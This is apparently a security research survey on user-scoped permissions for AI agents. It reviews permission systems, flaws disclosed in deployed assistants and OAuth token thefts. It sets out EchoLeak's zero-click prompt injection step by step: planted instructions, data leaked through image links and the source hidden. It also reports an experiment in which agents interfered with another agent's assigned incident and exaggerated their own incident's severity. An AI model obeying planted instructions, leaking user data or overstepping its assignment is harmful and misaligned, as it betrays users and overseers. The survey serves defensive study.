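*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system designed on the assumption that the model, the request and all the data may be hostile. Each permission pairs a data item with a recipient, such as a passport number with an airline. The agent writes a plan that refers to private items by name, and GAAP tracks each item through the plan. Before an item goes to a recipient for the first time, GAAP asks the user for permission and saves the answer.

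GAAP also logs the data it has disclosed, which helps it follow that data from one task to the next. Suppose an airline receives the user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number and asks the user before sharing it. Tracking data this way would help with attacks that are stored in a saved file and take effect in a later session.

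Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and GAAP blocked them all. It reduced the number of completed tasks by up to 10%. On two larger sets of tasks, it took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent. It asked users 1.5 questions per task, or 3.8 if it did not save their answers. GAAP's guarantee covers only disclosures the user has not approved, and it excludes private data the user types into the request.

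Saved answers reduce the number of questions, but they turn permission for one task into permission for later ones. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies this problem in long-running agents, where an approval given for a harmless task can later authorise a harmful action. Once a user has let an assistant send a file's contents to a supplier, GAAP won't ask again about that file and that supplier, even if a hijacked agent is sending it.

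| Design | Effect on p | What a hijacked session can lose |
|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | None | Data the task may carry, through its allowed sinks |
| Progent | None | Whatever the allowed calls and arguments can reach |
| MiniScope | None | Anything within the approved scopes |
| CaMeL | Lower for attacks that need a new step | Data that the policy lets the planned steps send |
| GAAP | None | Items the user has approved for a given recipient |

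These designs affect an attacker's total gain only by changing the values in those two columns. They do not limit how many users the attacker can target, and none of them compares one user's sessions with another's.

### Can permissions keep up with tasks?

Kanchi (2026) argues in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that least privilege for each task is "not achievable at scale". Companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. An incident coordinator may have permission to change every security incident in a queue but be responsible for only one. Kanchi argues that no company rewrites its access policy for each ticket, so people rely on procedures and review to stay within their assignments.

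Kanchi's own experiment suggests a way around this. Two agents each had to resolve one security incident before a deadline, competing for the same limited help, and both had permission to change either incident. No attacker was involved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 24. When Kanchi added a monitor that checked every action against a written list of assignments, without changing either agent's permissions, interference fell to zero for both models.

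Kanchi maintains that this does not contradict the objection, since the agents' permissions stayed broad. But containment works the same whether the permission system or a second check refuses an action. A company can keep roles that change slowly if it has an accurate and current record of who is doing what. The list in the experiment was deliberately simple, and Kanchi expects disputed or changing assignments to be harder to enforce.

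The monitor also could not stop an agent from doing harm within its assignment. Even with the monitor in place, an agent occasionally exaggerated the severity of its own incident and so took the shared help away from the other agent. A hijacked assistant exploits the same gap when it publishes a secret in a permitted review comment.

Automatic policy generation is meant to produce the record of each task from the user's words. *Beyond OAuth* presents PAuth, in which each service uses a language model to work out which calls a request implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and asks the user about any other amount or recipient.

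PAuth blocked all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. It let 71 of the 100 harmless tasks run without interruption in their original wording, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote them to include every detail. The other 29 had left out a detail, such as which channels were meant in a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", so PAuth had to ask the user. The 71% is probably the better guide to everyday use, although some of AgentDojo's tasks are deliberately vague to give attackers an opportunity.

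Models also make mistakes when they write policies. Zhu and colleagues found that commercial models chose the smallest sufficient set of permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. In Stanley and colleagues' tests, five of the seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against Conseca, which uses an isolated model to write its policies. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model asked to write rules in one step got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong. The model also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, so a rule meant for the assigned nurse could apply to every nurse.

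The consequences of an omission depend on how a system uses what the model writes. PAuth refuses any call that no rule permits, so a missing rule usually leads to an unnecessary question. But if a rule that grants access is missing a condition, it lets in people who should have been kept out.

A task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published tables for 517 programming interfaces. For each operation, the tables list the scopes that permit it. Any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Two scopes may both permit the operation a task needs, while each also allows something the other does not.

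The wording of a request matters even more. "Summarise this week's mail" implies a few operations and no need to send anything outside. "Deal with my inbox" could require the agent to read any message, open any attachment and reply to anyone. For a request like the second, a system can ask the user about each step, which removes much of the point of having an agent, or grant permissions almost as broad as the user's own.

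## Flaws and permissions found in deployed assistants

Security researchers have also attacked the assistants that people use at work. Several attacks succeeded even though the assistant had only its user's permissions. Other flaws arose because an agent used somebody else's permissions or returned another customer's data. Only the first group can show what limiting an assistant to its user's permissions fails to contain.

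### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing its user. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot was limited to its user's permissions when this happened. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a Copilot that could read the victim's mail and any files the victim could access, while the attacker could not query Copilot at all.

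Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sent an email that read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI assistant. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts did not recognise it as an attack.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with internal documents. To make this more likely, the attacker had repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence.
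3. Copilot followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and added it to the web address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed links in a less common notation.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. The page accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The service contacted the attacker's server, and the attacker read the data from the address.

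The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker had also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source.

One answer could not leak a whole mailbox. Ravia says the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, meaning the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and a few details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. A web address is also too short to hold a folder of documents, though it can fit a password or a few paragraphs. But the email stayed in the mailbox, so it could have leaked other data if Copilot retrieved it for a later question.

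To send the email to a whole company, the attacker would have needed little more than a list of addresses. The email needed no attachment and could come from any sender. The attacker also didn't need to know anything about the recipient, because the email asked for whatever was most sensitive and used headings that suit almost any workplace. As an illustration, if an attacker writes to 5,000 employees, 2,000 of them use Copilot, and half of those ask a question that retrieves the email, the attacker gets a short text from each of 1,000 people. In practice, a mass mailing would also increase the risk that somebody notices and reports the email.

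EchoLeak also suggests that real hijacks are correlated, roughly as in the earlier case where a few texts each work on some of the assistants. Every customer relied on the same classifier, link filter and list of approved sites, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack. Only the users' questions varied, which changed the chance that Copilot would retrieve the email.

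Shared defences also made the flaw easy to repair. Microsoft closed it for all customers in May 2025 by changing its own servers, and the researchers published their findings in June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and Reddy and Gujral also found no evidence of attacks outside the laboratory.

Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in presenting the flaw as serious, but Microsoft also rated it critical. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave it a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores measure how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows, but not how many people one attacker could target with the same text.

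### Later flaws in user-scoped assistants

Researchers have since found similar flaws in Copilot and in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from many sources.

| Flaw | Assistant | What the victim had to do | How data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Image address, through Teams |
| ShadowLeak | Deep Research, connected to Gmail | Use the agent with the mailbox | The agent visited the attacker's address |
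| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link | Image address, through Bing |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Image address, link to a saved file, or code |

In ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, the agent's request to the attacker came from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might therefore record nothing. This makes harvesting harder to notice, because a company that watches for many employees' computers contacting the same unfamiliar address would miss it.

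SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis found in 2026, used a link whose address contained a request to Copilot. The Next Web reports that the attack could reach whatever the signed-in user could access, including one-time login codes and password-reset links in the inbox. Such codes often remain valid for several minutes, so an attacker who acts quickly could get into the user's other accounts. Copilot read only its user's mail, as user scoping requires, but that mail could give an attacker access to accounts beyond it. Varonis writes on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that the attack could also extract calendars and stored files.

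In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on Copilot, found by the team that had discovered EchoLeak and is now part of Cato Networks. As with EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed them between September and November, and that a documented block on outgoing traffic from the code Copilot runs had failed. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, but the three attacks support its conclusion, since they worked even after Microsoft had closed other routes out of Copilot.

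Outsiders can also plant instructions in places that many employees read. Willison (2025) summarises a test, also by Cato, of a connector for Atlassian's office software. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee uses an assistant to process it. The assistant follows the instructions with internal privileges, presumably the employee's own, and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it. The ticket carries both the instructions and the stolen data, as a public comment did in the code review experiments. An attacker could submit many tickets to a support team and wait for different employees to process them.

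A disclosed flaw shows that an attack was possible, but not how often it happened. Researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing, so fixed flaws are over-represented. Flaws that attackers keep secret are missing. Copilot's repeated appearances may also reflect how much researchers study it.

Nobody has reported victims of EchoLeak, ShadowLeak or ReLeak, but these attacks leave few traces. An employee targeted by EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so it could look for attacks more easily than its customers could, though it also had an interest in finding none.

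### Agents that use their maker's permissions

Copilot Studio's maker credentials are riskiest when an agent is open to the public. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that by default, web chat does not require users to sign in. Any visitor could therefore act through the maker's account. The visitor may not need prompt injection, because a plain question would be enough if the agent will look up the answer.

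The Copilot Studio flaw CVE-2026-21520 is harder to classify. Researchers at Capsule Security found that an outsider could type instructions into a SharePoint form whose entries an agent processed. According to Adversa AI, the text overrode the agent's instructions and made it send data out through a connected email tool. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the official record, describes the attacker as unauthenticated. Someone who has not signed in has no permission to see internal data, so the agent was not limited to the permissions of the person filling in the form.

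It is less clear whose permissions the agent used. An agent that processes each form as it arrives has no signed-in user, so it needs stored credentials, such as its maker's. With the maker's credentials, a single form could expose everything the maker had connected to the agent. If an employee instead asks the agent to go through the forms, it may have only that employee's permissions, and the flaw resembles EchoLeak.

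Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. According to Claw Times, Capsule found that the patch did not fully prevent data theft. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covers a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Salesforce fixed the scenario Capsule described and, by default, now asks a person to confirm before an agent acts through email.

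Sources also disagree on whether anyone attacked real customers through the Copilot Studio flaw. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists it as "Not Exploited". OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says that both this flaw and the Salesforce flaw caused actual harm. The entry is based on an article about the researchers' findings and probably misreports their demonstration as a theft. Attack counts based on lists like this will therefore include some tests.

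Fixes for such flaws often target the malicious text and leave the agent's permissions unchanged. Researchers at Zenity, another security company, built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio and made it leak data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the problem within two months, but the researchers, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, concluded from further tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised their text. A filter makes a hijack less likely, but an attacker who gets past it with new wording can still use all the permissions the agent had before.

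### Asana's mixed-up customers

In May 2025, the project-management company Asana released a connector that let assistants such as ChatGPT query its customers' projects. On 4 June, Asana discovered a fault that could give users data from other organisations. The exposed data could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. Nudge Security reports that Asana estimated the fault affected about 1,000 customers, and that no outside attacker had caused it.

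Nudge Security also describes the exposed data as limited to what the connector's user had permission to see, which is puzzling if the data belonged to another company. A possible explanation comes from Adversa AI, a vendor, and not from Asana. It says the connector kept copies of earlier results and reused them without checking again which organisation was asking. The connector could therefore fetch a result with one employee's permissions and later give the copy to someone at another company. If this is right, user scoping worked when the connector fetched the data but failed when it delivered the copy.

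Asana took the connector offline, informed customers on 16 June and restored it the next day, according to Mashable (2025). UpGuard reports that customers could request logs to check whether their data had reached others, and that Asana asked them to delete any data that was not theirs. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the exposure lasted a month.

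The fault is an example of the danger Saltzer and Schroeder feared from mechanisms that many users share. Customers had separate permissions, but one connector served them all. If Adversa AI is right, the data someone received depended on what other customers had recently requested, so an attacker might have found the fault difficult to exploit. But an attacker could have collected whatever data turned up without hijacking anyone's assistant.

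### Frameworks that leave the check to developers

Companies that build their own agents often start from a framework, a package of ready-made code that connects a model to tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the amount, customer or recipient in a tool call against a policy before running it.

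Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated shop whose agent could change the account that receives the shop's money. The test used a fixed request naming an attacker's account in place of a hijacked model's output. LangChain checked that the tool existed and that the request had the right format, then made the change.

The audit does not establish whose permissions such agents hold. If a developer gives the agent the user's own token, the service behind the tool can still refuse any action the user isn't allowed to take. The gap is more dangerous when an agent uses one key for all of a shop's customers. Whose payments the agent accesses then depends on the model, which is how an impostor got other customers' data in the shop that Debi and colleagues tested. These frameworks don't limit agents to their users' permissions, so developers have to do so through the credentials they connect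 or the checks they add.

Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and does not claim a specific vulnerability in any of the products. The paper also promotes its own remedy, ScopeGate, a program that compares each call with rules the operator wrote in advance. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could learn from earlier refusals. An earlier version let through payments whose amount was not a number. ScopeGate's rules can restrict payouts to approved accounts, but they would need a separate list for each user to limit an agent to its user's permissions.

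### Measurements of apps' permissions

In Microsoft 365, an app with delegated permissions acts for a signed-in user and can access only what that user can. An app with application permissions can access data across the whole organisation, even when no one is signed in. Choosing between them is much like choosing between limiting an agent to its user's permissions and giving it a shared account.

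In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected data on more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365 but found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Those apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each, and about a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than ten. Vacation Tracker, an app for booking time off, had an application permission to change every employee's calendar. Seismic for Outlook, a sales tool, could read the organisation's entire directory. Few of these apps are agents, but an attacker who hijacked an agent with Vacation Tracker's permissions could reach every calendar through a single session.

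Longo and colleagues compared each app's permissions with those of apps that serve a similar purpose and flagged 139 of the 1,069 (13%) as unusual. Some of these requested less access than their peers or used narrower permissions than usual, so the 13% is not the share of apps with excessive permissions. The researchers inspected eight flagged apps by hand and judged the permissions excessive or hard to justify in six, although their descriptions clearly support only four. The comparison also misses excess common to a whole category. For example, two notification apps could read Teams conversations without an obvious need, but they did not stand out because many other notification apps could do the same.

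*OAuthHub* (2026) examines 62 apps for Google's office software. Most asked for unrestricted permission to read and change a type of data but needed only a small part of it. For example, apps that save files to Google Drive often requested broad write access when they needed access only to certain folders. The researchers inferred these needs from the apps' descriptions because the code is not public, so some of the inferences may be wrong.

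Neither study counts how many files or messages an ordinary employee can open, so neither gives the number of readers, k, needed for the earlier calculations.

### Connectors without a sign-in

Many connectors lack the sign-in step through which an agent normally gets its user's permissions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 working servers on the internet that offer tools under the Model Context Protocol:

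| How clients authenticate | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Of these methods, only OAuth has a standard way for each user to sign in and link their own account. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports even less use of OAuth in a smaller sample, with 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacking it. The study also found 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no credentials. An attacker who finds such a tool can call it without hijacking an agent.

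These are percentages of servers, not users, so a connector with a million users counts the same as an abandoned test. Most of the servers without authentication that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one, meant for a company's internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Servers that use OAuth can have serious flaws too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many of these could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The 119 were probably weaker than average, though, because the researchers focused on servers where new client programs can register automatically, and strict company access controls kept them from testing another 316 candidates.

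### Surveys of security staff

In a January 2025 survey of 420 IT and security professionals, 58% said they had difficulty enforcing proper privilege levels, and 79% of organisations expressed confidence in their security programmes (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The survey covered online business software in general, not AI agents specifically. Valence Security, which sells tools for such problems, commissioned it, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results. The responses reflect what security staff believe about their organisations, which may differ from what an audit would find.

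A survey published a year later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), did ask about agents. In it, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 79% agreed that agents create new access pathways that are difficult to monitor. The sample was 228 professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, distributes the report. These results don't establish whether user scoping is common. A user-scoped agent almost always has more access than its current task requires, so a respondent whose company uses only user-scoped agents could truthfully agree with the first statement.

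The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey commissioned by Zenity, comes closer to measuring events. In it, 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. "Intended" can be read in different ways, so a respondent might count both an agent that sent a file its user was allowed to send but had not meant to, and an agent that opened a file its user was not allowed to see, though only the second would be a failure of user scoping.

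## Recorded thefts that collected many users' access

Researchers found most of the flaws in deployed assistants, and few of those flaws have known victims. Thefts of access tokens and login sessions, by contrast, have many known victims. Several times, thieves have collected access that hundreds of organisations or millions of people had each granted separately. None of the cases below required hijacking a model.

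### Early cases on Facebook and Gmail

In 2014, about 300,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz whose developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. At the time, Facebook let apps read some of the profile data of their users' friends. Facebook later estimated that the quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people, or almost 300 for each person who installed it. Cambridge Analytica said it received data on no more than 30 million. Each installation gave access only to one user's circle of friends, but together the circles covered a large part of Facebook.

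The leak formula for shared files gives a similar result. If 300,000 of roughly 200 million North American users installed the quiz, the chance that any one friend had installed it was about 0.15%. A person with 340 friends would have a 40% chance of exposure through at least one of them. About 70 million of the 87 million people exposed were in the United States, which is roughly a third of the North American users.

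The Google Docs worm of May 2017 spread through consent screens. Gmail users received an invitation to open a document, and the link led to Google's real consent screen, where an app named "Google Docs" requested permission to manage their mail and contacts. If they clicked "Allow", the app sent the same invitation to their contacts. Google stopped the worm within about an hour and reported that it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had over a billion users, so that could mean a million people. Google found that the app had used people's contacts but had not exposed other data, although it also had permission to manage their mail.

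In September 2018, attackers exploited a flaw in Facebook's "View As" feature, which let users see their profile as somebody else would. The feature mistakenly produced an access token for that other person. The attackers started with accounts they controlled and took tokens from friends, then from friends of friends, until they had about 400,000 accounts. They used some of these to take tokens for about 30 million people, fewer than the almost 50 million Facebook had first announced. They got contact details for about 29 million people and more personal information, such as recent searches, for 14 million of them. Facebook noticed unusual activity on 14 September but did not recognise it as an attack until 25 September.

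Each of the 30 million tokens stolen from Facebook opened only one person's account, so the theft is a clear example of collecting many users' access through grants that were each limited to one user.

### Persuading employees to approve an app

Attackers still trick people into granting access through consent screens. From mid-2025, callers posing as IT support staff persuaded employees to connect an app to their company's Salesforce system, which many companies use to store customer records. According to Microsoft, the callers guided employees through the OAuth consent steps for an app disguised as Data Loader, a genuine Salesforce tool. The app could then make requests on the employee's behalf.

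Krebs on Security (2025) links this campaign to data breaches at Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas, among others. Google disclosed in August 2025 that the callers had got into one of its Salesforce systems. Each grant gave the attackers one employee's access, but a single employee may be able to read a large part of a company's customer list. One successful call could be enough before the attackers moved on to the next company.

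Joshua Wright, a security specialist cited by Krebs on Security, calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl". Attackers who exploit it use the access a person already has, so they avoid the steps that security software usually looks for, such as installing malware or gaining higher privileges.

### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, thieves reached many companies at once by stealing OAuth tokens from the companies' shared supplier, Salesloft. Companies put Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads. Drift needed access to each customer's Salesforce system to record the leads, so it held tokens for many customers.

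Salesloft later published findings from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's systems. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

The thieves then used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In one sequence, they counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then requested details of users and up to 10,000 support cases. They deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

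Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Each token gave access to one organisation's data, so no company could have seen the whole campaign in its own logs.

Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it across all the victims for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company, to extend their access. Support cases are likely to contain these because customers sometimes paste a key into a request for help. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its stolen data and found 104 of its access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

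Salesloft's first public notice, on 20 August, mentioned a "security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security points out that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens that day, but customers had also connected Drift to Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and other services. Eight days later, on 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

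The thieves also took a smaller set of grants that belonged to individual users. Drift Email connected to people's mailboxes in Google Workspace, Google's office software. On 9 August, the thieves used its tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of accounts. They could open only mailboxes that somebody had connected to Drift, not those of other employees at the same company.

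In this case, user scoping protected only the people who had not connected a mailbox, because the store held the tokens of everyone who had. If a company gives all its employees an assistant and connects every mailbox, scoping would protect none of them from this kind of theft.

The Salesforce tokens gave broader access. Google advised victims to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", which suggests that Drift worked through one shared account for each company.

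### Gainsight and Klue

Three months later, the same thing happened to customers of Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their clients. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce announced that it had found unusual activity in Gainsight's apps and revoked all their tokens. In the announcement, reproduced in *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign* (Dissent, 2025), Salesforce blamed the apps' outside connection, not a flaw in its own platform. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, while Gainsight's chief executive said the company knew of only a handful of customers whose data had been affected. Both counts can be right, because a stolen token makes a system potentially affected even if nobody uses it.

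A spokesperson for ShinyHunters, a criminal group, told Dissent that the Drift and Gainsight thefts together affected almost 1,000 organisations. That roughly matches Google's figures but doesn't independently confirm them. Larsen told Krebs on Security that people who claimed responsibility for the Drift theft in 2025 seemed to know only what the press had reported. Criminals who demand ransoms also benefit from claiming large numbers.

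The group also told reporters that it had broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. Gainsight had been a Drift customer and had confirmed that it was a victim of that theft. If the claim is true, the thieves got from one supplier's token store to a second supplier's, and from there to more than 200 further systems.

Klue, which helps sales teams follow their competitors, lost its customers' tokens in June 2026. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) gives the findings of an outside investigation:

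1. On 11 June, an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to other companies' software.
2. The code collected customers' credentials, including access tokens and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
3. On 12 June, Salesforce warned Klue about suspicious activity coming from this service.
4. Klue shut down the affected software the same morning, disabled the stolen GitHub token and replaced its OAuth credentials.

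The investigators could not establish how the intruder had obtained the GitHub token. In its first statement (The Hacker News, 2026), Klue blamed an old credential linked to an integration service. The security company Huntress (2026), one of the victims, describes a credential that Klue had created to test a connection it later abandoned. These may all be the same credential.

Encrypting stored tokens would probably not have stopped the intruder, because the connecting service has to decrypt a token to use it, and code inside that service can then copy the token.

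Klue responded quickly by the standards of these cases, but too late to prevent the theft. Microsoft lists an internet address that queried customers' Salesforce systems through Klue's connection on 11 June, the day the intruder added the code. Klue warned its customers on 13 June but did not say which of them were affected. On 16 June, Huntress staff received emails with the subject line "top secret email" that gave the company 48 hours to make contact.

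Huntress checked its logs and found that the thieves had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Salesforce, and information about its employees from Gong, which records sales calls. The data did not include its products or passwords, so it gave the thieves no obvious way into another system. One of the files the thieves published had a name that suggested payment data from Stripe. Huntress had installed the Stripe connection but never used it, and the file held little more than dates. Huntress concluded that the thieves had exported everything the token could read without first checking what was valuable. When thieves export data in bulk like this, the loss depends largely on the token's permissions.

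The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including LastPass, BeyondTrust and several other security companies. A second, unidentified party later claimed to have data from the theft and named nearly 200 companies, but Huntress treats this claim as unverified. The true number is probably between the two figures, since some victims may not have gone public.

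Microsoft's investigators found that the thieves' activity in these campaigns often looked the same as legitimate use. It came through approved apps and valid tokens and produced none of the unusual sign-ins that security teams look for. A hijacked agent is hard to spot for the same reason.

### From one employee's grant to Vercel's customers

The theft most relevant to user-scoped agents began at Context.ai. In June 2025, the company released an office product whose AI agents could create documents and act in users' other applications. Individuals signed up and approved access to their own accounts, so Context.ai had access to tokens for many people at different organisations.

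Around February 2026, malware infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had reportedly downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox. The malware copied the employee's work credentials, and the attacker used them to get into Context.ai's cloud systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated the start of the intrusion to June 2024 but corrected this after Context.ai published its own account.

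Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes an intrusion that the company found and stopped in March. The company hired investigators, told one customer and closed the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Closing a product does not in itself cancel copied tokens, because the service that issued them may keep accepting them.

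Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. It was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the agents "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings permitted this. Vercel (2026) traces the attacker's path from there:

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. This gave access to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
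3. From that account, the attacker got into one of Vercel's internal environments.
4. There, the attacker listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often contain passwords and keys. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back, but Trend Micro reports that this option was off by default. Trend Micro also describes the unmarked variables as stored without encryption, while Vercel reports that the attacker decrypted them. They were evidently encrypted in some form, but not in a way that protected them from someone with internal access.

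Nobody has explained exactly how the attacker got from the employee's account to the internal environment, though the first steps are clearer. The token was limited to one employee, and everything after the takeover depended on what that employee's accounts could open. The customers whose secrets leaked had no relationship with Context.ai.

Vercel has not said how many customers were affected. It first identified "a limited subset" and later a small number of additional accounts. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project contains 10 to 30 environment variables, so even a few customers could lose hundreds of keys, each for a different system. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the theft. The customer said the key was stored only on Vercel. This is one person's report, but it suggests that at least one secret was circulating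 before customers knew to replace it.

Context.ai's product had hundreds of users across many organisations, and Vercel believes the theft may have affected them all. Unlike a sender of poisoned messages, someone with a copy of a token store can choose a target by searching for a token that gives access to something valuable. The average loss per user is then a poor guide to the harm, because one employee's access may matter more than all the other users' combined.

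The theft did not affect Context.ai's business customers. They ran its software in their own environments, so their tokens were not stored with other users' tokens.

### A connector that copied outgoing mail

Thieves can also put malicious code in the connector itself. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a free connector on a public software registry, was copying its users' mail. The connector let agents send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service, but a developer unaffiliated with Postmark had published it. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but the sixteenth added a line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer.

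People were downloading the connector about 1,500 times a week. Koi roughly estimated that about 300 organisations were using it, assuming that about a fifth of those downloads were in active use. Koi published its findings about a week after the malicious version appeared.

The agents in this case behaved correctly. When a user asked to send a message, the model called the right tool with the right recipient, and the connector sent the email using a permission it was supposed to have. Several task-scoping systems check tool calls before they reach the connector. Such a check would have approved these calls, because the connector added the extra recipient afterwards. To catch the extra recipient, a company would have had to inspect the messages the connector actually sent.

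The damage was limited because the added line copied only messages that passed through the connector, not older mail. But services like Postmark often deliver password resets and invoices, so the attacker could have used some of the copied messages to get into other accounts.

### Stolen sign-ins to Claude

In 2026, thieves took over Claude accounts using infostealers, malware that copies passwords and login data from the computers it infects. No supplier's token store was involved. Anthropic emailed affected users about the takeovers in late August, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* quotes the email at length.

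According to Anthropic's email, the malware was general-purpose and had no connection to Claude. It usually arrives with an unofficial download or a malicious app. One recipient traced the infection to a pirated game. The malware had copied many kinds of login data, and someone later began "picking the Claude sessions out".

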